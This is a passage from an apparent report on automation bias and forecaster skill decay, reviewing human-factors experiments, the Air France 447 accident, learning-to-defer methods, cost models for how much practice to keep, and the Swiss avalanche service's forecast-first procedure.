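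The students had identified 81–87% of faults correctly on their own, and they identified almost all of them with the aid while its diagnoses were correct. But after 18 correct diagnoses the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students using it ordered the wrong repair. Following a machine's wrong output is called a commission error. Of the 14 students working without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

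Manzey and colleagues logged every reading that the students opened. Of the 18 who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had looked at all the information they needed to see that it was wrong. The students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it spent no longer than on earlier faults. The researchers suggest that some of them looked without taking in what they saw, and that others noticed the contradiction but trusted the aid anyway. A weather service would not detect this kind of failure by recording which charts its forecasters open.

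The students made about as many of these errors with each version of the aid. The rate was 43% for those who received only a diagnosis, 50% for those who also received recommendations and 36% for those whose aid carried out the repair. With 14 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. But it doesn't support the idea that people avoid automation bias when the machine only provides analysis, as weather guidance does, and leaves the decision to them.

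### Whether more automation makes takeover harder

In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris published an early experiment on this question. Volunteers did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applied rules to recommend a choice, and the researchers varied how much control the volunteers kept. When the expert system failed, those who had been less aware of the situation took longer to decide. Endsley and Kiris thought this was most likely because people who watch a system process information more passively than people who operate it. Volunteers with full automation knew the basic facts but had a poorer grasp of what they meant. The experiment was too short for skills to fade from disuse, so the result is good evidence that a takeover can go badly without long-term deskilling.

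Other experiments gave mixed results. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), for example, tested other ways of sharing a control task and found that operators' awareness tended to be better with more automation. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

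Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so the team worked with rankings. Within each experiment they ranked the designs from least to most automated, ranked people's results in the same way, and calculated how well the two orders agreed. Their measure was Kendall's tau, which in its simplest form is

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs of designs that appear in the same order in both rankings, and $D$ is the number that appear in opposite orders. If performance falls with every increase in automation, $\tau$ is −1. The table shows the averages.

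| Measure | Experiments | Average $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore went with better results in routine operation and worse results after a breakdown. Psychologists call this the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder, as Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues explain in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The workload result narrowly missed statistical significance. The figures don't measure how much worse people did, because $\tau$ treats a two-second delay and a ten-minute delay alike if both were statistically significant.

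The harm seemed to grow most when the machine began choosing the action as well as analysing the situation. In the six experiments that compared designs with and without this step, the average $\tau$ was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. A plausible reason is that people remember and understand a choice better when they have made it themselves. If the result holds for forecasting, forecasters will find it harder to take over from software that proposes warnings than from software that only supplies guidance.

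But the figure of −0.90 rests on only two experiments, because the other four did not measure performance after a breakdown. Both came from the same Berlin research group as two of the meta-analysis's authors. In the final session of one of them, the life-support experiment, everyone had to work by hand again. Students whose aid had recommended actions did as well as those who had received only a diagnosis. Performance slipped only in the group whose aid had also carried out the repair, and only slightly, so the harm appeared one stage later than in the meta-analysis. Leaving out both Berlin experiments would weaken the average for performance after a breakdown from −0.34 to about −0.17. Overall, there is reasonable evidence of some trade-off in laboratory tasks, but only weak evidence of a sharp line between analysing and choosing.

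### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

These experiments also relied mostly on students. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, found that only four of 18 experiments had tested anyone else, and one of those gave military staff a task outside their expertise. They saw little sign of the predicted trade-off in the four. Only one of the four, a study of air traffic controllers, had measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect of automation.

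Their count leaves out some relevant evidence from another of the four experiments, because its pilots received wrong advice instead of losing the automation. Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder gave airline pilots an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. According to Manzey and colleagues, the pilots made better decisions with the aid when it was right. When it was wrong, they did worse than pilots with no aid, and often followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The harm was greater when the aid recommended an action than when it only reported where the ice was. This is good evidence that professionals are also susceptible to automation bias.

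Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then reported their own experiment in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Eight licensed crews ran realistic scenarios in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant's control room. They followed operating procedures either by hand or with one of three versions of a computer system, each of which did more of the work than the last. During a test of the pressure relief system, a valve stuck open, and the crews had to deal with the consequences as further problems developed.

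The lumberjack effect predicts that the crews with the most automation would have been less aware of the situation and handled the fault worst. Jamieson and Skraaning found that awareness was higher with more automation, and they found no effect on workload or on how well crews handled the fault. The slides for Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, apparently cover the same experiment. In them, the effect on awareness was large, with the degree of automation explaining about 30% of the variation that other factors had left unexplained.

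The slides also cover three other simulator studies. In one, more automated procedures sped up routine work but did not affect performance after a failure, though the study was small and most participants were engineers working alone. In another, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power while operators helped it through faults. The researchers searched 144 observations for people who had fallen out of the loop and found 17 probable cases. After experts examined these, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred. In the third, they tried to calculate how automated each of six realistic scenarios was, and found that different formulas could support almost any answer.

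Wickens and colleagues replied that the valve experiment was not a proper test. Their most important objection was that the valve failed but the procedure system did not, and a crew with a working computer assistant might well handle a stuck valve better. They also objected to the measure of awareness, which compared the crews' views on which plant readings mattered with the views of experts. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between performance in routine running and performance during a failure. Eight crews may also have been too few to reveal a difference.

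Jamieson and Skraaning answered the last point by adding data from two more scenarios, and again found no significant effect. Their answer to the crews' own ratings is weaker. The more automated the procedures were, the more the crews felt out of the loop, as the lumberjack effect would predict. Jamieson and Skraaning discounted this because performance had not suffered, and suggested that the crews might have been unfamiliar with the new system. That is possible, but the crews may also have been compensating for a difficulty that they would not overcome in worse conditions.

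Wickens and colleagues have shown that people who learn a task in a few hours tend to do worse after losing a lot of automation than after losing a little. Jamieson and Skraaning have shown that this finding may not apply to experienced crews running a complex plant, and that more automation doesn't necessarily make such crews worse at handling a fault in the plant itself. Neither group has shown what happens when licensed crews lose automated procedures they have come to depend on. For a weather service, a plant fault such as a stuck valve is like a storm that changes course while the guidance follows it correctly. Losing the automated procedures is like losing the guidance, which is the case services most need to know about.

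### What counts as a failure

This disagreement led to a wider argument in 2024, when Skraaning and Jamieson used three aviation accidents and incidents in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* to argue that researchers define automation failure too narrowly. In a typical experiment, the automation suddenly stops or gives wrong answers for no visible reason, whereas real failures often occur when automation works as designed but with bad information. In 2009, a faulty altimeter on a Turkish Airlines flight approaching Amsterdam indicated that the aircraft was almost on the ground, so the automatic throttle reduced the engines to idle, as it would for a landing. The crew noticed the falling speed too late, and nine people died.

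Most of the researchers who responded wanted to widen the analysis or classify the failures differently. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, argued for studying how the whole system of people and machines responds. van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, offered a classification to complement Skraaning and Jamieson's. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues, more practically, that specialists in human factors should concentrate on whether the display shows the crew what the automation is doing, since accidents also happen when the automation works as designed. At least one defender of the lumberjack effect accepted that a stuck valve was a realistic failure to test but rejected the experiment on other grounds.

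The definition matters because different failures test different parts of a takeover. A shutdown is obvious, so an experiment that uses one mainly tests whether people can work out what is happening and act. The meta-analysis's figure of −0.34 comes from breakdowns of this kind. When the machine gives a wrong answer, as in the life-support and icing experiments, the test is whether people notice and diagnose the error. Forecasters have to do the same when their guidance looks normal but is wrong, and the evidence of human error is stronger for this kind of failure.

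### Rail signallers

Rail signallers set the routes that trains take through junctions, and on busy lines software does much of this from the timetable. In 2015 Nora Balfe, Sarah Sharples and John Wilson reported a simulator experiment with working signallers. At the lowest level of automation the signallers routed every train themselves, at the middle level trains followed paths set in advance, and at the highest level the software chose the routes. The signallers used each level both in normal running and during disruption.

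The signallers rated their workload lower as automation increased, even during disruption. Performance also varied least between signallers at the highest level of automation. The researchers concluded that the results strongly supported automation, though the middle level offered much of the benefit and would probably be cheaper and simpler.

This is encouraging evidence from experts, but the disruption was to the railway, not the automation. Like the nuclear crews, the signallers had to handle a difficult situation with their automation, which is easier than handling one without it. Together, the two studies suggest that automation doesn't leave skilled people helpless in every emergency. They don't show that the same people could take over if the software stopped or routed trains wrongly.

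### Air France 447

The loss of Air France flight 447 shows how a takeover can fail even when people notice the problem at once. This account follows the 2012 final report by the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau.

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet, with the autopilot on. About eight minutes after the captain left the cockpit to rest, leaving two co-pilots in charge, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. Without consistent readings, the autopilot and the automatic thrust control switched off. The flight-control computers also switched to a mode that no longer prevented the pilots from stalling the aircraft, that is, flying it at too steep an angle to the air for the wings to hold it up.

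When the automation disconnected, the aircraft was in level flight with working engines. The pilots mainly had to hold a suitable pitch and thrust until the speed readings came back, which took about a minute at most. One co-pilot took the controls almost immediately, and the other soon remarked that they had lost the speed readings. But neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft lost speed as it climbed to about 38,000 feet.

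A stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Neither pilot mentioned it, and the pilot flying kept pulling back. The aircraft stalled and began to fall. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot switched off, but he did not identify the stall either. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than three minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

The early mistakes on the controls came mainly from a lack of practice. The BEA found that neither co-pilot had been trained to fly manually at high altitude, where an aircraft responds more sharply than it does near the ground, or to use the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. The co-pilots had missed learning these skills rather than lost them, and ordinary flights did not fill the gap because the autopilot did the flying at that height.

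The pilots' failure to recognise the stall was largely a loss of situation awareness, and the aircraft's displays contributed to it. No instrument showed the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. The flight director, a display that shows a pilot how to move the controls, disappeared and came back, and the BEA thought it may have led the pilots to believe that pulling up was right. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the data, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the speed readings became valid again and the warning came back, so a pilot could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the stall.

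The captain's part in the accident is the best evidence that rusty handling was not the only problem. He had nearly 11,000 flying hours, but when he returned to the cockpit the aircraft was already falling, the warning was intermittent, and his two colleagues could not explain what had happened. His experience did not make up for the minute and a half he had missed. But even the captain's awareness depended partly on practice. The BEA pointed out that pilots had little exposure to stalls and stall warnings in training, and a crew that had often felt an aircraft shake as it approached a stall might have recognised the cause in time. Practice therefore affects whether people understand a failure as well as how well they respond once they do.

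### Forecasters who stay with the guidance

Direct evidence on forecasters is much thinner. One difficulty is that staying close to the guidance is usually right, so a forecaster who does it isn't necessarily biased. Suppose a forecaster combines the guidance with a forecast of their own:

$$\text{official} = \text{guidance} + w \times (\text{own} - \text{guidance})$$

A $w$ of zero means copying the guidance, and a $w$ of 1 means ignoring it. If the two forecasts make independent errors and neither is biased, the best choice is

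$$w = \frac{\text{MSE of guidance}}{\text{MSE of guidance} + \text{MSE of own forecast}}$$

In the hypothetical weather service whose forecasters slowly lost their skill, the mean squared errors were at first 4.0 for the guidance and 6.0 for the forecaster's unaided forecast, so the best weight $w$ on the forecaster's own forecast was 0.4. Ten years later the errors were 2.5 and 9.0, and the best $w$ was about 0.2, so it was sensible for the forecaster to rely more on the guidance. But on a night when the expected squared error of the guidance jumps to 25, the best $w$ is about 0.7. The forecaster then has to give most of the weight to their own forecast, after years of learning to rely on the guidance.

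Anchoring is the tendency to adjust too little from a number one has already seen. To measure it in forecasters, a service would need forecasts they wrote before seeing the model guidance. A slow change in the official forecast is weak evidence of anchoring by itself, because it can be deliberate. The US National Hurricane Center moves its storm tracks gradually on purpose.

When forecasters are late to recognize a model's failure, it can be hard to tell why, as a snowstorm on the US East Coast in January 2000 shows. American models placed the heaviest snow too far offshore until the evening of 24 January, and many warnings came only hours before the snow. Raleigh, North Carolina, had about 20 inches, a record for the city. Forecasters may have kept relying on the models after observations began to contradict them. They may also have had too little other evidence to justify forecasting a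 record snowfall that the models didn't show.

Forecasters can also reject a model's confident prediction, as they did in Oklahoma in May 2026, when they rightly issued no warning despite a high probability from ProbSevere. They had radar data to compare with the probability and were still making the warning decision themselves, so they didn't have to take over from software. If they had been supervising software that issued its own warnings, they would have had to notice the error and stop the warning before it went out.

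## Calculating how much work people should keep

It costs money to have forecasters decide on every warning, as they did in Oklahoma, and on most days the guidance might do as well without them. A service can calculate how much of this work is worth keeping, but the result depends on whether it counts only today's forecast or also the skill its forecasters will have in a few years.

### The rule for a single forecast

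If only today's forecast counts, a person should handle a case when the expected gain in accuracy is worth more than their time. According to *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an expert is worth consulting on a forecast if the expert's expected squared error plus a fee is smaller than the automated forecast's expected squared error.

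Suppose a weather service decides that editing a temperature forecast is worth a forecaster's time only if it reduces the squared error by at least 1. On an ordinary day, the service expects editing to reduce the error from 4.0 to 3.4, so it issues the model's forecast unchanged. Before a heatwave, it expects a reduction from 9 to 4, so the forecaster edits.

The service therefore needs an estimate for each case rather than an average over the year. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) argued in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* that choosing which cases to automate is a separate problem from finding out whether people or algorithms do better overall, and that the choice depends on estimating the errors of both for each case.

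### Learning to defer

"Learning to defer" is a machine-learning method for making this choice. Developers train an algorithm on past cases that include the expert's answer and the correct one. The algorithm learns both to answer and to recognise which cases it should pass to the expert. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set out the standard rule for problems with a fixed list of possible answers. The algorithm should defer when

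$$P(\text{expert is right} \mid \text{case}) \ge P(\text{most likely answer is right} \mid \text{case})$$

For example, an algorithm might be 70% sure that an airport will stay clear of fog. If the forecaster has been right in 80% of similar cases, the algorithm passes the case to them. On a windy night, when the algorithm is 99% sure, it makes the forecast itself. A forecaster who is less accurate overall can still be worth consulting, because they may know things that are missing from the algorithm's data.

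In one common version, developers add "defer" to the list of possible answers. Training always raises the score of the correct answer, and raises the score of "defer" only when the expert was right.

The standard method treats the forecaster's skill as fixed. It uses old cases to estimate the chance that the forecaster is right, and the formula doesn't let that chance change over time. If the forecaster was right about fog 80% of the time when the developers collected the data, the algorithm keeps using 80%. Once in service, the algorithm receives the forecaster's answers only for the cases it passes to them.

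Researchers have begun to allow for changes in people's performance within a working day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose rate of correctly clearing healthy patients fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Their system tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right and adjusts how many cases it passes on. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that models people as warming up, then tiring as their cases accumulate, and starting fresh the next day. Both teams used simulated experts.

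Neither system accounts for skill that fades over years because someone gets too few cases. A system that tracks the expert's accuracy could speed up the loss. Forecasters who are out of practice make more mistakes, so the system would send them fewer cases, and they would get even less practice.

### A calculation with invented numbers

To include this effect, let $K$ be the forecasters' skill, from 0 (no help when the guidance fails) to 1 (able to cope fully), and let $s$ be the practice share. All the numbers here are invented. Each year, practice closes up to 30% of the gap between current and full skill, in proportion to $s$. Forgetting removes up to 10% of current skill, in proportion to $1-s$. Skill settles where the two balance:

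$$0.3s(1-K) = 0.1(1-s)K \quad\Rightarrow\quad K = \frac{0.3s}{0.3s+0.1(1-s)}$$

Forecasters who work through half the cases keep a skill of 0.75, and those who work through a quarter keep 0.5. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) derives the same long-run formula for a person who hands a fixed fraction of tasks to AI. The result depends heavily on how fast people learn relative to how fast they forget. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) assumes equal rates, so someone who does half the work keeps only half their potential skill.

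Now let a case cost 1 unit if a person works through it and nothing if the guidance goes out unchanged. Let $F$ be the chance that the model fails multiplied by the loss if nobody can cope. The average cost per case is then

$$s + F(1-K)$$

This assumes that people don't improve on the guidance while it works, so the only benefit of practice is the skill it preserves.

| Practice share | Long-run skill | Cost per case, $F=1$ | Cost per case, $F=0.4$ |
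|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.000 | 0.400 |
| 5% | 0.14 | 0.914 | **0.395** |
| 20% | 0.43 | 0.771 | 0.429 |
| 37% | 0.64 | **0.732** | 0.515 |
| 60% | 0.82 | 0.782 | 0.673 |
| 100% | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The exact minimum comes from setting the cost of slightly more practice equal to the loss it prevents:

$$1 = \frac{3F}{(1+2s)^2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{\sqrt{3F}-1}{2}$$

With $F=1$, the best practice share is about 37%, which maintains a skill of 0.63. With $F=0.4$, it is only about 5%, and skill falls to 0.13. If $F$ is a third or less, the best share is zero.

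If an unhandled failure causes a loss of 20 units, the first case describes a model that fails once in 20 forecasts, and the second describes a better model that fails once in 50. The loss per failure is 7.3 units with the first model, because skilled forecasters prevent most of the damage, and 17.4 units with the better one. The average loss from failures falls only from 0.37 to 0.35 units per forecast, because the service has used nearly all the benefit of the better model to save working time.

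The savings also come long before the losses. If fully skilled forecasters suddenly cut their practice share to 5%, they still have about three quarters of their skill after three years. A manager who leaves at that point will have cut costs with little visible harm. Caosun and Aral show that even a decision-maker who foresees the loss of skill may rationally adopt AI that eventually leaves the worker less productive than before. This happens more often when the decision-maker has a shorter time horizon.

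### When people choose their own practice share

The calculation assumes that the service sets a practice share and keeps to it. Huang and Vishnoi also examine what happens when people rely more on AI whenever it outperforms them. These people drift either towards full skill and no reliance on AI, or towards no skill and complete reliance.

Their formula for the tipping point can use the same learning and forgetting rates. If the AI and the person both start at 0.5 on the skill scale, the person recovers full skill if they begin by delegating less than 75% of tasks. If both start at 0.9, the limit is 25%. A better AI is harder to outperform, so less initial reliance is enough to start the decline.

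The extreme outcomes follow partly from assuming that people respond only to performance and that unused skill falls to zero. Even so, a forecaster who sees the guidance outperform their own forecasts on most ordinary days has a reason to practice less and less. Reserving a fixed share of the work for people prevents this. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, finds a similar effect in a model of people who copy their more successful peers. A temporary period of low AI prices can leave them relying on AI after prices go back up.

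### A fuller model of skill kept in reserve

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) presents the most useful published model for a forecasting service. The model describes people who look for errors with the help of an automated checker, such as engineers reviewing software changes. Unlike the simple calculation, it includes both failures that last for some time and the contributions people make while the machine is working.

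The chance of catching an error depends on the reviewers' skill, the checker and some basic evidence that anyone could use. Reviewers lose 15% of their skill each period and regain it through routine work or separate training. The organisation chooses the amounts of work and training that minimise their cost plus the expected harm from missed errors. In the illustration, the checker is out of service 20% of the time, usually for several periods in a row. The table compares three checkers after a long spell without a failure.

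| Checker | Practice share | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least accurate | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most accurate | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

All three checkers fail equally often, so rarer failures can't explain the loss of skill. A more accurate checker leaves people with less to add when it is working, which makes their skill less worth maintaining. Better weather guidance may reduce the value of practice both by failing less often and by leaving fewer ordinary errors to correct.

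The organisation in this model foresees the loss of skill and bears all the harm from missed errors. Over the long run it misses 8.8% of errors with the best checker and 15.0% with the worst, but during interruptions it misses 41.3% with the best and 23.0% with the worst. An organisation that bears only part of the harm keeps even less skill. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm catches 23% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50% for one that bears all of it. This is a concern for weather services, which don't bear most of the damage when a warning fails.

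Gan and Gan chose the numbers for illustration, and several of their assumptions are doubtful for forecasting:

- **Staff recognise the failure.** The calculation leaves out guidance that is wrong but looks normal.
- **People and the checker provide independent evidence.** A forecaster and a model that both rely on the same faulty analysis do not.
- **Errors are equally common whether or not the checker works.** In forecasting, the weather that defeats a model may also be the hardest for a person to predict, so a service using this calculation would keep too little skill.
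- **New training helps from the next period.** The recovery in the last column is no use in a six-hour outage, when forecasters have only the skill they started with.

The main result can also reverse if a better tool makes expert interpretation more valuable. A service would have to test whether its most skilled forecasters gain more from the guidance than less skilled ones do.

### Separating practice from live work

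With a simulator, forecasters can practise on past cases while using the guidance for live ones. Suppose they learn as much from a replayed case as from a live one, but the replayed case costs half as much, perhaps because nobody is waiting for the forecast. With $F=0.4$, the best amount of practice rises from about 5 to 27 cases for every 100 live forecasts. Skill rises from 0.13 to 0.53, and the total cost falls from 0.40 to 0.32 units per live forecast.

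In this calculation, halving the price of practice has the same effect on skill as doubling $F$. If failures then become half as frequent, the best level of skill drops back to 0.13 unless practice gets cheaper again. Gan and Gan's organisation could already buy training separately from routine work, and the first units of training were cheap. With the best checker, it bought a little training but still caught only 21.5% of errors when the checker first failed.

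A simulator can also provide failures that live work no longer does. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model a firm that keeps workers involved so that they can take over from AI. They assume that people learn best from a system that usually works but occasionally fails, so a very reliable one may leave them little to learn from. *The Institutional Window* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest share of cases people must work on to stop their skill from falling:

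$$h_{\min} = \frac{\gamma}{\varphi\pi+\gamma}$$

$\pi$ is the chance that the AI fails, $\varphi$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ is the forgetting rate. If $\varphi$ is 0.3 and $\gamma$ is 0.1, the share is 63% when the AI fails once in five cases, 87% when it fails once in 20 and 94% when it fails once in 50. Rarer failures would therefore increase the practice people need to maintain their skill but reduce the amount worth providing.

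This formula is probably too pessimistic for forecasters because it counts learning only from cases where the AI fails. Forecasters who write down their own forecast can also learn on days when the guidance is right. But the formula shows why a simulator should include plenty of failures, not just a random sample of ordinary days.

Singh and colleagues also consider who should get the practice. If the firm only needs a fallback, it should involve its least-skilled workers most, because they have the most to learn and cost the least to bring towards a useful level of skill. This supports giving trainees a larger share of the practice than veterans. When firms compete for staff, however, they can have more reason to involve workers who are already skilled, because those workers value further skill most.

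### What a service can measure

A service can estimate its practice share from editing logs if the logs distinguish forecasts that someone worked through from those they only opened. It can use rosters to calculate the cost of that time, and verification to measure how much people's changes improve the guidance. To measure how well people forecast without guidance, it can give them replayed cases with the model output hidden.

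The learning and forgetting rates are harder to measure, because the service has to repeat these tests and record how much each person practised in between. Gan and Gan calculate that, in their illustration, even a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases would be too imprecise to detect the skill lost in one period. A forecast office would have to combine results from many people or wait several years.

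Borrowing the rates from another profession isn't safe. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) describes the rate of skill loss as the best-measured quantity in its model, citing a meta-analysis of 53 studies in which performance fell by about 1.4 standard deviations after a year without practice. But *The enrichment paradox* (2026) fitted one model to four fields and found rates that differed about 25-fold. That comparison is rough because the fits used different timescales and each rate was chosen to reproduce an observed decline, but much smaller differences would still matter. In the invented example with $F=1$, a fivefold reduction in the forgetting rate, from 0.1 to 0.02, lowers the best practice share from 37% to 21% and raises skill to 0.79.

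$F$ is the hardest quantity to measure. Suppose a model has run for 1,000 days without a serious failure. At the usual 95% confidence level, its true failure rate could be anywhere from zero to about three in 1,000 days. If an unhandled failure would cause a loss of 300 units, $F$ could be anywhere from 0 to 0.9, and the optimal practice share from 0 to 32%. A major upgrade to the model would make even this record less useful. The service also has little evidence of what happens when a failure goes unhandled, because somebody usually copes at least partly.

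The service doesn't need to know $F$ if it sets a minimum standard. It decides how well its forecasters must perform without the guidance, tests them, and gives them enough practice to pass. In Gan and Gan's example, requiring staff to catch at least half of all errors during any interruption adds nothing to the cost with the two weaker checkers and adds about 15% with the best one.

The standard must also allow for skill lost before new training takes effect. If forecasters lose 10% of their skill each period and retraining takes three periods to help, they need to start with $1/0.9^3$, or about 1.37, times the minimum skill. The service still has to set that minimum by judging how bad a forecast the public should have to accept on a night without guidance, but it can at least check whether its forecasters meet it.

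## Working methods and training that keep people practised

If a service sets a standard for how well its forecasters must perform without guidance, it has to give them enough practice to meet it. They can practise during live work, by forecasting before they see the guidance or doing some of the routine work by hand, or they can use simulators and refresher courses. These methods may improve people's decisions at the time without preserving their ability to work unaided, or the reverse. Most studies measure the immediate effect on decisions, and very few test whether people can still work unaided months later.

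### Forecasting before seeing the guidance

In a forecast-first procedure, the forecaster writes a forecast from observations and weather charts, then opens the model guidance and decides what to issue. For tomorrow's weather in a few towns, this might take twenty minutes. It exercises some of the skills that pilots seemed to lose most easily, such as combining information and making estimates. It also gives the service a record of unaided forecasts to score, provided forecasters haven't already seen the guidance elsewhere, such as in a weather app.

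The Swiss avalanche service builds its daily routine around assessments that forecasters draft independently. The WSL Institute for Snow and Avalanche Research (SLF) in Davos rates the danger in 149 small regions from 1 (low) to 5 (very high), and divides most levels into minus, neutral and plus. In 2022, according to Swissinfo, three forecasters normally examined the data independently in the morning, wrote their assessment in the afternoon, and then compared it with a machine-learning model's forecast. Ottmer (2022) reports that when the model's forecast differed, they re-examined their assessment and sometimes revised it.

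The service has since made the model part of the procedure, which Winkler, Trachsel and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE*, describe:

1. Each of the two or three forecasters on duty drafts a danger map of the whole country, independently of the others.
2. A "virtual forecaster" turns the model's output for 142 weather stations into a draft in the same format.
3. Software converts each rating into a number (3-minus is 2.67, 3 is 3 and 3-plus is 3.33) and averages the drafts for each region.
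4. The forecasters discuss the average and depart from it if they have good reason.

By February 2025 the model's draft was in operational use. SLF forecaster Frank Techel said in an interview with Hartl (2025), in *World of Science*, that the service takes the median of two people's drafts and the model's. Winkler and colleagues had described a mean, and the choice matters when the model is badly wrong. If both forecasters choose 3 and the model's rating is 2-minus, the mean is 2.56, close to 3-minus, but the median is 3. The model therefore affects the median only when the two people disagree, by determining where it falls between their ratings. If one person chooses 3-plus, the other 4-minus and the model's rating is 3-plus, the discussion starts at 3-plus, and whoever prefers 4-minus has to explain why. Techel said the aim was to stop a strong personality from pushing a proposal through.

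The forecasters can also exclude a draft, for example the model's because it rained all the way up to the weather stations, or a trainee's because the trainee is still learning. A trainee can therefore forecast the whole country on every shift and compare the result with experienced colleagues' drafts without affecting the public forecast. This gives a beginner far more practice than correcting occasional exceptions.

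Forecasters also get practice when they disagree with the model and have to work out why. In these cases, Techel asks whether he has overlooked something or the model lacks information. For example, the danger-level model has no information about avalanches that have already happened, so a forecaster who has heard about several large ones is probably right to rate the danger higher. But when an old weak layer is slowly stabilising, the model often lowers the danger sooner than the forecasters do, and they don't yet know whether they are too cautious or the model fails to account for the layer.

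In winter 2023–24, while the virtual forecaster was still being tested, its rating was within one sub-level of the published one in 88% of cases. Two human forecasters agree that closely 95% of the time. Agreement doesn't show which rating was right, so Techel, Purves and colleagues (2025), in *Can model-based avalanche forecasts match the discriminatory skill of human danger-level forecasts?*, used 4,200 reported avalanches from three winters to calculate how much more often avalanches occurred with each step up in rating, allowing for how common each rating was. For natural avalanches, the typical increase per step was about 2.2-fold in the official forecast and between 1.6- and 2.1-fold in three models. A steeper increase means a forecast better separates dangerous conditions from safe ones, so the official forecast was slightly better than the models at this.

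Independent drafting may not have caused this lead. The forecasters had field observations that the models lacked, and although they drafted independently of one another, they could look at the models' output while they worked. The comparison is evidence that their forecasts were good, but not that they retained their skill, because it did not test how well they would have forecast without any model.

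### Experiments on the order of advice

Experiments in other fields have tested whether people do better if they decide before seeing a machine's advice. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians diagnosed cases best when they received AI advice after making an initial diagnosis, less well when they had it from the start, and worst without it. Those who diagnosed first processed the clinical information more thoroughly and were better at telling correct advice from incorrect.

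*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) found no such overall benefit. In three experiments, people judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. Delaying the advice made no significant difference to their performance. In one experiment, people saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted their own, and they followed it less often than when it appeared alongside the photographs. Following the AI less often can protect people from its mistakes, but it also means they reject more correct advice.

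Joaquin (2023) reports a similar drawback in financial decisions. People who received an algorithm's advice after deciding were more prone to underreact to new information than people who received it before. A forecaster who has already written down 31°C may likewise be slow to accept good guidance of 35°C.

The Swiss service partly avoids this problem by combining the drafts with a fixed rule before anyone defends their own. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested an equivalent rule for yes-or-no decisions. A person and an AI judge each case independently, and a second person decides if the two disagree. The result is always the majority view of the three, but the second person judges only the disputed cases.

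Berger and colleagues simulated this procedure with more than 41,000 existing judgments on subjects such as skin cancer and faked videos. It was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who received the AI's advice and then decided. When the AI correctly contradicted them, those people accepted its answer only 34% of the time, whereas an independent second person agreed with it 71% of the time. The procedure required a second person in 22–49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

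But when the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than people with AI advice and 17 points less accurate than people working alone. This is a serious drawback for a service preparing for model failures. The Swiss forecasters' power to exclude the model is therefore important, provided they recognise when to use it.

The rule also works only if people keep their skill. If each person is right with probability $p_H$, the AI is right with probability $p_{AI}$, and all three make independent errors, the chance that the majority is right is

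$$p_H^2 + 2p_H(1-p_H)\,p_{AI}$$

When a model that is right 90% of the time votes with two people who are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 92.8% of the time. If each person's accuracy falls to 60%, the majority is right only 79.2% of the time, and the model would do better alone. The vote improves on the model only when each person is right more than 75% of the time. Below that, the service should keep people's drafts as practice but stop letting them outvote the model.

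People may learn less than expected from making a decision before seeing an AI's recommendation. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) describes three experiments in which Gajos and Mamykina asked people to judge the nutrients in meals. People learned from an AI's explanations when it gave no recommendation. When they decided first and then saw its recommendation and explanation, they learned no more than people who were only told whether they were right. Checking yesterday's draft forecast against the actual weather may therefore matter at least as much for a forecaster's long-term skill as comparing today's draft with the model guidance.

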